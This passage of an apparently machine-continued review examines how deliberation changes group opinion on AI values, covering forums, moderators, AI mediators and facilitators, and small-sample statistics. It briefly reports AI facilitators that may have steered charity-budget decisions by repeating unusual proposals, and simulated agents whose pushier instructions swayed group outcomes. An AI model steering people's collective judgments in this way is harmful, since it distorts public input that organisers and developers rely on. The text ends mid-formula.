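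The variance of Metaverse participants' ratings typically fell by 4.0%, but people who only answered the questionnaire twice converged more. Relative to them, the event left participants more divided on the typical question. Without this comparison group, an organiser might conclude that deliberation had built a little consensus.

The fall was 9.3% in the generative-AI forum and 5.8% in the comparison group. But when Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups question by question, the median difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Most of the convergence on a typical question would probably have happened without the forum.

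A smaller spread is therefore weak evidence that discussion produced consensus, especially when the standard deviation falls as little as it did on most of the vTaiwan statements.

### What people said in 116 groups

Goyal and colleagues also looked for reasons opinions changed. They couldn't match the Meta discussions closely enough to the survey questions, so they used a 2021 event called Shaping Our Future, which brought together 617 people from 38 US colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The participants discussed electoral reform in 60 groups, and climate and economic policy in another 56. The event wasn't about AI and had no comparison group, but transcripts were available for every group.

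The researchers used language models from OpenAI to rate 6,232 statements in three ways:

- *Support*: whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2).
- *Justification*: how far the statement used examples or anecdotes to back up the speaker's point, from 1 to 5.
- *Novelty*: how far it introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions, from 1 to 5.

They then tested whether a group's average scores predicted how its members' opinions changed, adjusting for their initial opinions, the number of statements and the proposal under discussion. The test used 460 observations, from three proposals in each of 60 groups and five in each of 56.

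Support was the strongest predictor. If statements in one group averaged 1.5 for support and those in another averaged 1, members of the first group ended up about 0.8 points more favourable on a 0–10 scale. This effect was larger when speakers gave more examples and anecdotes (p = 0.021). Novelty made no detectable difference.

Opinion change could have caused the support, since someone whom the briefing had already persuaded would speak in favour of the proposal and rate it higher afterwards. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of the group. Their opinions also moved towards what the others had said, by about 0.6 points for the same difference in support.

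This is the study's best evidence that participants influenced one another. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, so silent members would have little reason to lean the same way as the speakers unless the discussion affected them. One possible exception is that people who have already changed their minds may stay silent when someone else makes their point for them.

The findings about justification are less secure. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people adopt well-reasoned arguments, but their measure counts only examples and anecdotes, so a careful argument without an example would score poorly. They checked the support ratings against human judgments, but not the ratings for justification and novelty. The statistical analysis allows some groups to vary more than others, but it treats a group's discussions of different proposals as independent, which could make a p-value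 of 0.021 too small. This problem is much less likely to overturn the overall effect of support, which is about 12 times its standard error.

If the groups in the Meta forums influenced their members similarly, that could also help explain the opinion mixing. Suppose one group hears mostly support for a proposal and another hears mostly opposition. Their members will move in opposite directions and swap ranks in the whole sample, even if everyone keeps the same rank within their own group. Some of the reordering that Goyal and colleagues interpret as reconsideration may therefore depend on which group a person happened to join.

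## How moderators, group members and AI facilitators affect convergence

Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts from 116 groups and found that even people who said nothing moved towards what the others had said. This is good evidence that the group influenced them, but it doesn't show why they moved. A silent member may have heard a convincing argument, noticed that most of the group disagreed with them, or wanted to avoid standing out. The reason matters to an AI developer who plans to act on the group's answer, because someone who only went along with the others may return to their old opinion a week later.

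### Reasons, comparison and pressure

In the invented group, Person 1 raised their rating of the statement about refusing harmful requests from 2 to 4. Perhaps Person 6 gave them a new reason by describing a case Person 1 had never considered. Person 1 could also have moved after learning only that the other five all agreed more with the statement. That is a sensible reason to suspect they had overlooked something, even if nobody explains what. Or Person 1 may have felt uncomfortable giving the lowest rating and chosen a 4 to fit in, without changing their mind.

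In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish *weighing the merits*, in which people respond to arguments and evidence, from *social dynamics*. People tend to seek approval and avoid disagreement, so social dynamics should usually make a group's answers more alike.

Social dynamics can also cause *group polarisation*, in which like-minded people end up further in the direction they already leaned. Suppose three people rate the statement 5, 5 and 6, each for a different reason. After hearing all three reasons, they may finish at 6, 6 and 7. Comparison can have the same effect if people who think of themselves as firm supporters discover that the others are just as firm. These three people are no further apart than before, because group polarisation is a change in the group's average, whereas vTaiwan's Polarisation Index measures spread.

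If three people share an opinion for different reasons, each can learn two more reasons from the others and reasonably hold the opinion more firmly. Yet the political scientist Lindell writes that more moderate opinions are normally seen as the desirable outcome of deliberation.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

An organiser with enough groups could randomly assign them to four versions of the same session. Members exchange only reasons in the first, see only each other's ratings in the second, do both in the third, and do neither in the fourth. If seeing the ratings alone produces most of the convergence, the arguments contributed little to it.

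Comparing public and private answers helps detect pressure to agree. People who agreed only to avoid conflict should return to their own opinion in private, as they did after the joint moral judgments in Keshmirian's study. Another questionnaire some weeks later would identify those who kept to their public answer for the rest of the day.

The direction in which opinions move also helps distinguish conformity from persuasion. Pressure to conform moves people towards their own group's majority view, so groups with different majorities should move further apart. A good argument can move a majority towards a minority view, and if every group hears it, they should all move in the same direction.

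Some evidence that seems to favour one explanation of opinion change also fits others. For example, Lindell mentions studies suggesting that people with less knowledge change their opinions more. They may have more to learn, they may defer to others more readily, and their answers may vary more even without discussion.

### Small groups in 21 Deliberative Polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of social dynamics in 21 Deliberative Polls on various issues. They analysed 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. So that they could compare different questions, they expressed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three quantities for each combination:

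- *Homogenisation* is the group's standard deviation before the discussion minus its standard deviation afterwards.
- *Polarisation* is how far the group's mean moves away from neutral, on the side where it started. Movement in the other direction, which counts as *moderation*, gives a negative value.
- *Domination* is how far the group's mean moves towards the initial mean of its socially advantaged members, who are the men, the better educated or the better off.

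On this scale, the invented group's standard deviation falls from 0.28 to 0.12 (dividing by six), so homogenisation is 0.16, out of a maximum of 0.5. The mean rises from 0.58 to 0.61, so polarisation is 0.03, and the group polarises slightly while converging strongly. If Persons 5 and 6 were the only graduates, domination by education would also be 0.03. A positive score doesn't show that anyone gave way to a more privileged speaker, because Persons 5 and 6 both lowered their ratings during the discussion and the mean rose only because Persons 1 and 2 raised theirs.

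If social dynamics were strong, homogenisation, polarisation and domination should usually all be well above zero. Luskin and colleagues found that none of the three was routine or strong. On average, members' views within a group became very slightly more alike and slightly more moderate, and the group moved slightly away from the views of its advantaged members. In Buenos Aires and Vancouver, about as many discussions moved a group's average towards the midpoint as away from it.

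Luskin and colleagues explain the faint patterns by what happens before a deliberation. In everyday life, people hear mainly from others like themselves, which drives opinions apart, while inattention and ignorance keep opinions near the middle. If the first force is a little stronger, careful discussion should undo some of its effect and bring people slightly closer. This explanation is possible but hard to test, because it depends on the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and thought, which nobody can observe. If groups had become slightly more divided, the same theory could have explained that as a correction of ignorance.

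The patterns are also small enough that they could have more ordinary causes. In Meta's forums, the spread of opinion fell slightly even among people who answered the questionnaire twice without deliberating. Regression to the mean could produce some of the shift toward moderate views, because a group's first mean is used both to classify which side the group is on and as the baseline for measuring its change.

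The main finding is negative and holds only for averages, so opposite reactions in different groups could have cancelled out. The polls also had features that weaken social dynamics, including trained moderators, balanced briefings, and no need to reach a joint decision. Luskin and colleagues say that the results depend on such design choices. A company that asked six of its most enthusiastic users to reach a consensus would have none of these protections.

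### Moderators who push and moderators who don't

Sanchini, Songhorian and colleagues, in *Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, tested how much a moderator should intervene. They had 274 Italian students rate statements about genetic testing and having children, read an hour's worth of background material, and rate the statements again. They then assigned the students at random to 90-minute discussions of three kinds:

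- *Observed*: A supervisor sat in the room and said nothing about the topic.
- *Passive moderation*: The moderator made sure that everyone could speak for about the same time.
- *Active moderation*: The moderator also asked students to justify their opinions and consider the implications, and raised viewpoints that nobody had mentioned.

The students answered the questionnaire again straight after the discussion and a month later. It had ten statements, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 10 and 50. Higher scores meant greater support for letting people make their own reproductive choices without interference. Sanchini and colleagues regard a rise in this score as a success for deliberation, since non-interference lets people with different moral views live together. The score therefore measures what students concluded, and a group that agreed unanimously on strict rules would count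 as a failure.

The three conditions didn't differ significantly straight after the discussions. A month later, the passively moderated students' scores had risen by about 1 point and the observed students' scores had fallen by about 0.6. That fall made up over a third of the raw difference between the two groups. Adjusted for age, degree course and first score, the difference was 1.65 points (p = 0.0019).

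Sanchini and colleagues conclude that passive moderation works better than active moderation, perhaps because students became defensive when a moderator questioned their views. But the direct comparison between the two styles has a p-value of 0.04, which misses the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.01. The paper also contains a labelling error. The 1-point rise appears under active moderation in the table of average scores, but under passive moderation in the other two tables and the text. The table of average scores is probably wrong, but if it is right, the conclusion about moderation styles is backwards.

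The article doesn't discuss convergence, but its published standard deviations give some evidence about it. From the first questionnaire to the one straight after the discussion, the standard deviation among observed students fell by about 10%, from 7.96 to 7.20 (Pitman-Morgan test, p ≈ 0.06). It hardly changed in the two moderated conditions (7.97 to 7.98 and 7.46 to 7.65), so the mix-up of their labels doesn't affect the comparison. This is only weak evidence, and it concerns the spread across all the students in a condition, not within each group. But a moderator who draws out quiet people may well preserve disagreements that would otherwise have disappeared.

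People may feel pressure to agree even when nobody is applying it. Nobody told the students to reach a consensus, yet 69% said that, to a high or very high degree, the discussion seemed designed to produce one.

### When a group closes the question early

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, asked 43 people without technical knowledge of AI whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve considered the question individually with an interviewer, and 31 considered it in eight groups of three to five. Everyone could request printed explanations of the system. Participants voted yes or no privately at the start and end, and each group made a joint decision in between.

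One group of retired volunteers started with three votes against the system and one in favour. Someone remarked that AI was coming whether they liked it or not. Another member switched to yes, "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". A third voted yes but admitted leaning towards no. The group approved the system without examining how it weighed job-seekers' characteristics. Schmude and colleagues see some signs of *groupthink*, in which members value harmony above scrutiny, but hesitate to use the label because the members showed their doubts openly.

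The private ballots alone would not have revealed this. At the end, all four voted yes in private too, including the one who wanted an overall solution and the one leaning towards no. People who have just said yes aloud may feel bound to repeat it on paper a few minutes later.

Another group started with three votes for the system and one against, and ended with all four against. The change is easier to explain here, because one member read out that the algorithm scored men higher than women and counted care duties only against women. That member and the two others who had supported the system all changed their votes. Both groups unanimously adopted what had been the minority view, which pressure from the majority can't explain.

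A count of the published votes, which is not in the article, shows that 11 of the 31 people in groups changed their private vote, compared with two of the 12 who worked alone. Eight of the 11 moved towards their group's joint decision and three moved away from it. Four groups were privately unanimous before the discussion and only three afterwards, because in three groups where everyone had opposed the system, one member came to support it. A group of five job-seekers jointly decided no, although four had privately voted yes beforehand and three still did afterwards. Groups could attach conditions to a joint decision, which may explain part of the mismatch.

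### An AI mediator that writes the statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants don't talk to each other directly. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

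1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election and shows the group the most successful statements.
4. Members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner.
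5. The system drafts revised statements, and members rank those and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Since people can like a statement without changing their minds, the researchers measured convergence by comparing how divided groups were on the question itself before and after the deliberation. Groups were less divided afterwards.

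The design makes it hard to say why views converged, because a group statement tells each member both what the others think and why they think it. In a repeat of the experiment with a representative sample of the UK population, separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. Pressure from each group's own majority would not normally cause this. Shared reasons could cause it, but so could a slant in the mediator, because the same system wrote the statements for every group.

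The mediator also affected how much weight each view received. In the first statements, it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. A dissenter who writes a detailed critique can therefore gain influence. This might be desirable, but an organiser should know about it before describing the final statement as the group's common ground.

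### AI facilitators and the division of a charity budget

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI facilitator that joins a live text chat. In two studies, groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members privately divided the budget, discussed it for five minutes, and privately divided it again.

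The first study, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, used one model and compared two sets of instructions for it against having no facilitator. The *summarisation* facilitator recapped what people had said. The *principles* facilitator looked for specific problems, such as agreement without justification, and intervened with questions.

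Parisi and colleagues measured consensus before and after each discussion with *Krippendorff's alpha*, rescaled so that agreement no better than chance scores 25 instead of 0 and identical answers score 100 instead of 1. Consensus did not rise significantly more with a facilitator, although the estimated effects were all positive.

Scores had little room to improve. In the first round, the median score after discussion was 91.1, and across the rounds at least a quarter of the scores were at the maximum. Participants also had a reason to agree apart from being persuaded, because groups with more consensus had more say in how the researchers divided a real donation of $7,200. Someone who preferred an animal charity could gain influence by matching the others' figures. The study therefore can't show whether a facilitator would help people who disagree about something important and gain nothing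 by agreeing.

The facilitators did affect what groups decided. The average share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarisation facilitator. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent, and perhaps more respectable, by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis in advance. If the statistical test treated each group member as independent, its p-values below 0.001 are too small. Even so, this possible effect on decisions is serious because an organiser who measured only consensus would not notice it.

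### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion that it doesn't join. In the October 2026 experiment on AI-guided reflection, 1,173 people in 391 groups of three discussed one of three US policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before talking, each participant spent seven minutes answering questions from a chatbot instructed not to push them in any direction, writing down their thoughts in response to fixed questions, or watching an unrelated video.

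| | AI-guided reflection | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the activity | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change during the activity | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between the most extreme members during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The changes are measured in points on a seven-point scale, regardless of direction. About one person in six changed their answer after watching an unrelated video, which gives an idea of how unsettled the answers were. The chatbot prompted more changes before the discussion, but by the end people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, so the chatbot seems to have brought forward some changes that would have happened anyway.

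*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* suggests that the chatbot may have helped groups build a deeper consensus, because their most extreme members moved closest together during the discussion. But the paper reports no test of whether the narrowing differed between conditions. The narrowing of 0.37 in the video condition has a p-value of 0.008, which implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the AI condition has a similar standard error, the difference of 0.19 between the two conditions has a standard error of about 0.20 and could easily be due to chance.

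The total change covers the whole session, while the narrowing covers only the discussion. If the seven minutes of reflection pushed some members further apart, the discussion might only have brought them back to where they started. This could have happened in the written condition, where people took more extreme positions after reflecting than those who had watched the video. Finding out which groups ended up closest would require comparing the gaps between members at the start of the session with those at the end.

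The evidence is stronger for an effect on the conversation itself. A language model scored the transcripts for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (adjusted p = 0.026). The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. So AI preparation may improve how people argue without making them change their minds more.

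### Discussing with AI agents, or sending one

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported an experiment on AI policy itself. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. On the topic of privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance and another was requiring consent for the use of personal data. Each person went through three processes in random order, each with a different topic:

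- *Direct discussion*: The person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- *Pluralistic agents*: An AI agent interviewed the person and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- *Single AI*: One AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself.

People's own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after their agent had discussed the budget for them (p = 0.004). The difference is clear but small, so most of the change didn't depend on people taking part in the discussion themselves. Some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group answered twice without a discussion in between.

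Neither figure measures convergence within a group, because no participant talked to another human. An average change of 15 points could mean that people moved towards the agents' views, away from them, or in different directions.

In an earlier stage, agents representing invented people agreed very easily when drafting rules for governing groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions reached agreement by the earliest point at which the process could end. The researchers switched to budgets so that the agents would have something to disagree about. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, the group's decision was closer to the wishes of people whose agents spoke later or had instructions to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The agents' apparent consensus may therefore depend partly on who gave their agent the pushiest instructions.

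In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simple game to study mixed groups of people and AI agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs of players described the same abstract shape and then saw how similar their descriptions were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions. Compared with all-human groups, consensus was 8% higher when one player in eight was an agent, 23% lower when a third were, and 14.5% lower when half were. When three-quarters were agents, consensus was strong again, but the people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares instead of saying that it looked like a sitting rabbit.

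Players were reluctant to copy partners they believed to be AI, but they adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm. That is sensible in this game, because the aim is to match and one description is as good as another. People who care about privacy have better reasons to resist the group's view.

### Enjoying the process

At the end of the second charity study, participants compared all three rounds and preferred the two with an AI facilitator to the one without (p < 0.001). Participants in the first study preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Those two models wrote more than twice as much as Haiku, and GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three human members combined.

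Participants' ratings straight after each round, however, barely differed. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction in the second study was 4.5 with either facilitator or none, and the average for feeling heard was 4.4 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. The preference seems to have appeared only when people compared the rounds, and Parisi and colleagues suggest that novelty may have contributed.

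Many participants said they liked the facilitators for including everyone, but members' shares of the messages were as unequal as before. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Message counts are a narrow measure of inclusion, since a summary can draw attention to a quiet person's point without that person writing more. But participants' ratings of how heard they felt hadn't risen either.

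Anthis and colleagues also found clear differences in satisfaction, which averaged 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for a single AI. An organiser could use these figures to choose a process that people would accept, but they don't measure whether the process brought people closer to agreement.

### From charities and genetics to AI values

Only some of these experiments concern AI. Schmude and colleagues asked about a particular public system, and Anthis and colleagues asked about priorities for AI safety. The reflection experiment included police use of facial recognition as one of its three topics. Across all conditions combined, participants came to oppose it slightly more. The other results come from discussions of genetic testing, charities, abstract shapes, and various social and political questions. Only the study by Schmude and colleagues provides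 private answers from before and after a discussion among people that was only about AI, and those answers are yes-or-no votes from 31 people.

The bioethics experiment is probably the closest substitute, because students also had to apply moral views to a technology that many of them knew little about. The charity studies are less comparable because participants largely agreed from the start and benefited from agreeing more, whereas groups discussing what an AI system should refuse to do may have deep disagreements and no such incentive.

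The ways people influence each other are likely to carry over to deliberation about AI values better than effect sizes do. Whatever the topic, someone can give way for the sake of an overall solution. But people may have less settled opinions about AI agents than about abortion or public broadcasting, which would make them easier to persuade.

Steering could matter more when the subject is AI, because a language model that moderates a discussion about how language models should behave comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Even without deliberate bias, the model may affect the result just by repeating one member's proposal. Neither Kendall's W nor the standard deviation would reveal this, since a group can converge just as closely on a steered answer as on any other. An organiser could check for steering by randomly assigning groups different facilitators, including human ones,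 and comparing what the groups decide as well as how much they agree.

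## Small samples: few people and fewer groups

Using random assignment to check whether a facilitator is steering a group takes a good number of groups. Having many people doesn't make up for having few groups, because people who have talked to each other no longer provide separate evidence. If one member of a six-person group describes a data leak that ruined a friend's career, all six may rate privacy higher afterwards because of that one story.

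### Why sixty people can count as thirty

The within-group correlation measures how much more alike members of one discussion group are than people from different groups. It is the share of the total variance in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. At 0, group members resemble each other no more than strangers do, and at 1 they all give the same answer. The *design effect* turns this correlation into a correction for the precision of an average:

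design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

For ten groups of six with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 60 participants therefore provide as much information about average opinion as 30 people who never met. They would provide more in smaller groups and much less in larger ones.

| How 60 people meet | Design effect | Equivalent number of separate people |
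|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 3 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 10 groups of 6 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 5 groups of 12 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 1 group of 60 | 12.8 | 5 |

Adding people to a single discussion soon stops helping. If the correlation between members' responses is 0.2, one group can never provide more information than five independent people, even if a thousand attend. Even that limit overstates what one group provides, because researchers can't estimate the correlation from a single group. If all its members move towards privacy, researchers can't tell without other groups to compare whether discussion usually has this effect or whether someone in this group happened to tell a persuasive story.

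Even a tiny correlation between members of the same group matters when groups are large. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 22,473 patients in 38 hospitals, half of which used a risk score to guide treatment. Patients received the recommended care 77.3% of the time in those hospitals and 75.3% of the time in the others. An analysis that ignored the hospitals would have given a p-value below 0.001, but the correct analysis gave 0.56. With about 590 patients per hospital, a correlation of just 0.01 would have produced a design effect of almost 7.

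In a deliberation, the correlation can also show whether group members moved closer together. If an organiser forms groups at random, members' ratings should initially be no more alike than those of people in different groups. Suppose the variance of everyone's ratings is 3.5 before and after, but the within-group correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. The average variance inside the groups then falls from 3.5 to 2.8. Each group has converged around a different point, so the overall variance doesn't show the change.

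The design effect corrects averages taken over people. Measures of agreement, such as Kendall's W or the standard deviation within a group, don't need that correction because each group produces only one figure. The fall in the invented group's standard deviation from 1.87 to 0.82 is one observation of how discussion changes the spread of opinion, and it would still be one observation if the group had twelve members.

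### Analysing a handful of groups

The simplest sound analysis is to reduce each group to one number, such as its average change in rating or the fall in the standard deviation of its ratings, and then compare those numbers between conditions with an ordinary test, such as a t-test. A study with ten groups of six people would therefore have ten data points.

A *multilevel model* uses every person's answer instead, and includes a term for each group that can raise or lower all its members' answers together. This makes it easier to adjust for age or education. But the model has to estimate how much groups differ, and that estimate is poor when there are few groups. Billot and colleagues say problems typically start below 30 groups, while *Guidelines for the content of statistical analysis plans in clinical trials* puts the limit at about 40. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised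 trials* reports simulations in which uncorrected models gave too many false positives even with 70 groups. Software can apply a small-sample correction, which reduces false positives but also makes the model less likely to detect a real effect.

The two-step analysis is safer when there are very few groups. *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial* sets out a plan for a medical trial with only six centres. The plan reduces each centre to one summary figure and gives all six equal weight.

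Even a valid test can detect little with only six groups. Suppose an organiser randomly gives three groups an AI facilitator and three a human one. There are 20 ways to choose which three get the AI facilitator. If those three all converge more than the other three, that is the most extreme of the 20 outcomes, and the reverse is equally extreme. A test that compares the result with all 20 therefore can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20 = 0.10. With four groups in each condition, there are 70 possible assignments and the smallest p-value is about 0.03. A result can then be significant at the 0.05 level, but only if every group in one condition converges more than every group in the other.

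### An exact test for the invented group

The same kind of counting works for one group's answers before and after a discussion. If nothing between the two questionnaires made a difference, each person's two answers could just as easily have come in the opposite order. An *exact test* swaps people's before and after answers in every possible combination and counts how often the result is at least as large as the one observed.

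Person 1 gave the same ranking twice, so swapping it changes nothing. The other five each have two possible orders, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 distinct arrangements. In the real one, Q, the quantity behind Kendall's W, rose by 88, from 30 to 118. Swapping one person's answers always makes this rise smaller:

| Person whose answers trade places | Rise in Q | Rise in W |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the real data) | 88 | 0.49 |
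| Person 3 | 70 | 0.39 |
| Person 5 | 68 | 0.38 |
| Person 2 | 66 | 0.37 |
| Person 6 | 50 | 0.28 |
| Person 4 | 10 | 0.06 |

When several people's answers are swapped, the reductions add up, so the observed rise is the largest of the 32 and the one-sided p-value is 1/32 = 0.031. If all five people's answers are swapped, Q falls by 88 instead of rising. A two-sided test also counts that arrangement, so its p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

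The one-sided figure looks better, but an organiser can use it only if they decided in advance to ignore any result in which the group moves apart. That is hard to justify because some groups in Rotterdam did move apart. The table also shows that the rise in W depends heavily on Person 4, who moved autonomy from first place to third. The rise almost disappears if that person's answers are reversed.

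Four people changed their ratings, so there are 16 arrangements. The fall in spread is again largest in the real data, so the p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625 one-sided and 2/16 = 0.125 two-sided.

The Pitman-Morgan test gave a two-sided p-value of about 0.01 for the same ratings because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, under which a strong enough correlation can make the p-value arbitrarily small. The exact test makes no assumption about the distribution and calculates the p-value from only the 16 arrangements. When four people change their answers, its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.125, however closely they converge, so a p-value of 0.125 is not evidence that the group failed to converge. At least six people must change their answers for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

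Both tests treat the six people's changes as separate events. If Person 6 made an argument that moved all the others, there was only one event, and the test should swap the whole group's answers at once. That leaves two arrangements, the real one and its reverse, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5, the lowest possible with one group. Ten groups that all converged would give 1,024 arrangements and a two-sided p-value of 0.002.

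The invented group's p-values can support only the claim that the order of these six people's answers probably wasn't arbitrary. They don't show that a seventh person would have converged, that the same six would have converged with another moderator, or what caused the result.

### What a dozen people can detect

The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With twelve people who answer twice, like the weapons experts, a paired t-test reaches 80% power only if the average change is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual changes. In the invented group, that standard deviation is 1.17 points. If twelve people's changes varied that much, their average rating would have to shift by slightly more than one point on the seven-point scale for the test to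 reach 80% power.

That calculation assumes the twelve people's responses are independent. In two groups of six with a within-group correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as six independent people, and the shift would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations, or 1.7 points, to be detected. Few discussions move average opinion that far. In Meta's generative-AI forum, the largest effect on any of the 38 proposals in any country was 1.15 points, on a longer scale.

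Parisi and colleagues planned their charity studies around the group as the unit. Each of their groups went through every condition, so they could compare a group with itself. For that kind of comparison, the number of groups is:

groups = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect to detect, in standard deviations of the difference between conditions. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first study aimed to detect an effect of 0.35 and made three comparisons, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three. The formula gives 86 groups for this study. It gives 264 for the second, which aimed to detect an effect of 0.19 with two comparisons.

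The researchers recruited enough people to meet both targets, but they discarded the whole group whenever one person dropped out. This left only 68 groups in one study and 225 in the other, which raised the smallest effects the studies could detect with 80% power to about 0.39 and 0.21, respectively. The problem is larger for an organiser running groups of six, because one dropout may waste five other people's time.

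Low power also makes studies that do find a significant effect likely to overestimate it. Suppose the real change is 0.3 standard deviations and twelve separate people take part. The test will be significant only if the average change in the sample is at least 0.64 standard deviations. This happens about 16% of the time, and the estimate is then more than twice the real effect. Journals and companies tend to publish significant results, so the published effects of small studies are likely to be exaggerated. If a later, larger study finds an effect half the size, its estimate may be the correct one.

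The other 84% of such studies would miss a real change. Reporting that opinion was stable would then be a mistake. The invented group's confidence interval, for example, included a change of a whole point in either direction.

To show stability, an organiser has to decide beforehand how small a change counts as no change, and then show that the whole interval fits inside that range. If the limit is half a point either way and people's changes vary as much as in the invented group, the usual test, which uses a 90% interval, would need about 50 independent people to have an 80% chance of showing stability, even if the true change were zero. With groups of six and a correlation of 0.2 between members of the same group, it would need about 100 people. Showing that a discussion changed nothing can therefore require more people than showing that it changed something.

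### Thirty-eight statements and one lucky result

An organiser who tests many statements will usually find a significant change somewhere. The generative-AI forum asked about 38 proposals. If a discussion had no effect and 38 tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

1 − 0.95³⁸ = 0.86

On average there would be about two false positives. Answers to different statements are usually related, because someone who distrusts chatbots will distrust them on several questions. This makes a result with no false positives more likely than the formula suggests, but any that do occur tend to cluster. Five significant changes on related statements can look like a consistent pattern when they all come from a single chance fluctuation.

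The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 38 statements the threshold becomes 0.0013. A small deliberation can hardly ever meet it, because in the exact test at least 11 people would have to change their answers on the same statement, all in the most favourable way. Choosing one main outcome in advance is more practical, and the organiser can still report results for the other statements as leads for a future study.

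Multiple tests and dependence between group members can together weaken the evidence that AI facilitators steered the charity decisions. Parisi and colleagues compared each of two facilitators with no facilitator for nine charities, making 18 comparisons. Correcting for these would lower the significance threshold to 0.0028, and the results for the Global Fund for Women, with p-values below 0.001, would still pass. But by the time members gave their final figures, each group had usually agreed on almost the same split. If the test counted each member separately and the correlation between members' final figures was 0.9, the design effect for groups of three would be 2.8. Adjusting for it would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.05, which is above the corrected threshold.

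Deciding whom to exclude after seeing the results also gives an organiser more chances to find an apparent effect. In the invented group, an organiser could exclude Person 1 or Person 6, whose rankings and ratings seem to contradict each other. Without Person 1, the average change in rating is −0.2 instead of +0.17, so the group seems to have moved against refusing. Without Person 6, it is +0.4. Both exclusions sound reasonable, so an organiser who tries both can choose which direction of change to report.

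Some exclusions are necessary. The weapons study, for example, left out two people because they had filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time. Such a rule is safest when the organiser writes it down before seeing any answers and publishes the results with and without the excluded people. But even a rule fixed in advance can bias a study. Discarding every group that loses a member may remove the groups in which people quarrelled, making discussion groups look more harmonious than they usually are.

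### Twelve people who set a standard for an AI model

A study in Montréal raises the related question of whether a figure for individuals can be compared with a figure for groups. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes how residents rated photographs of 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. An AI model learned to predict their scores and then rated about 45,000 images of the city. The residents were therefore setting the standard by which the model would judge a street.

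In *Street Review* (2025), 12 of the 28 people invited to the group sessions came, and they formed three groups of three to five. Each session lasted about three hours. Participants first rated the images individually, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and then discussed their reasons. Each group agreed on a joint rating and finished with a ranking task.

The thesis measures agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is calculated like the within-group correlation but with scores clustered by street instead of by group. It is near 1 when scores differ mainly between streets and near 0 when they differ mainly between raters. Agreement was higher for groups than for individuals on all four criteria, and higher on aesthetics than on inclusivity. Mushkani concludes that discussion increased convergence.

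Some of that increase would appear if nobody had spoken. An average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If *r* is the intraclass correlation for single raters, the figure for averages of *k* raters is:

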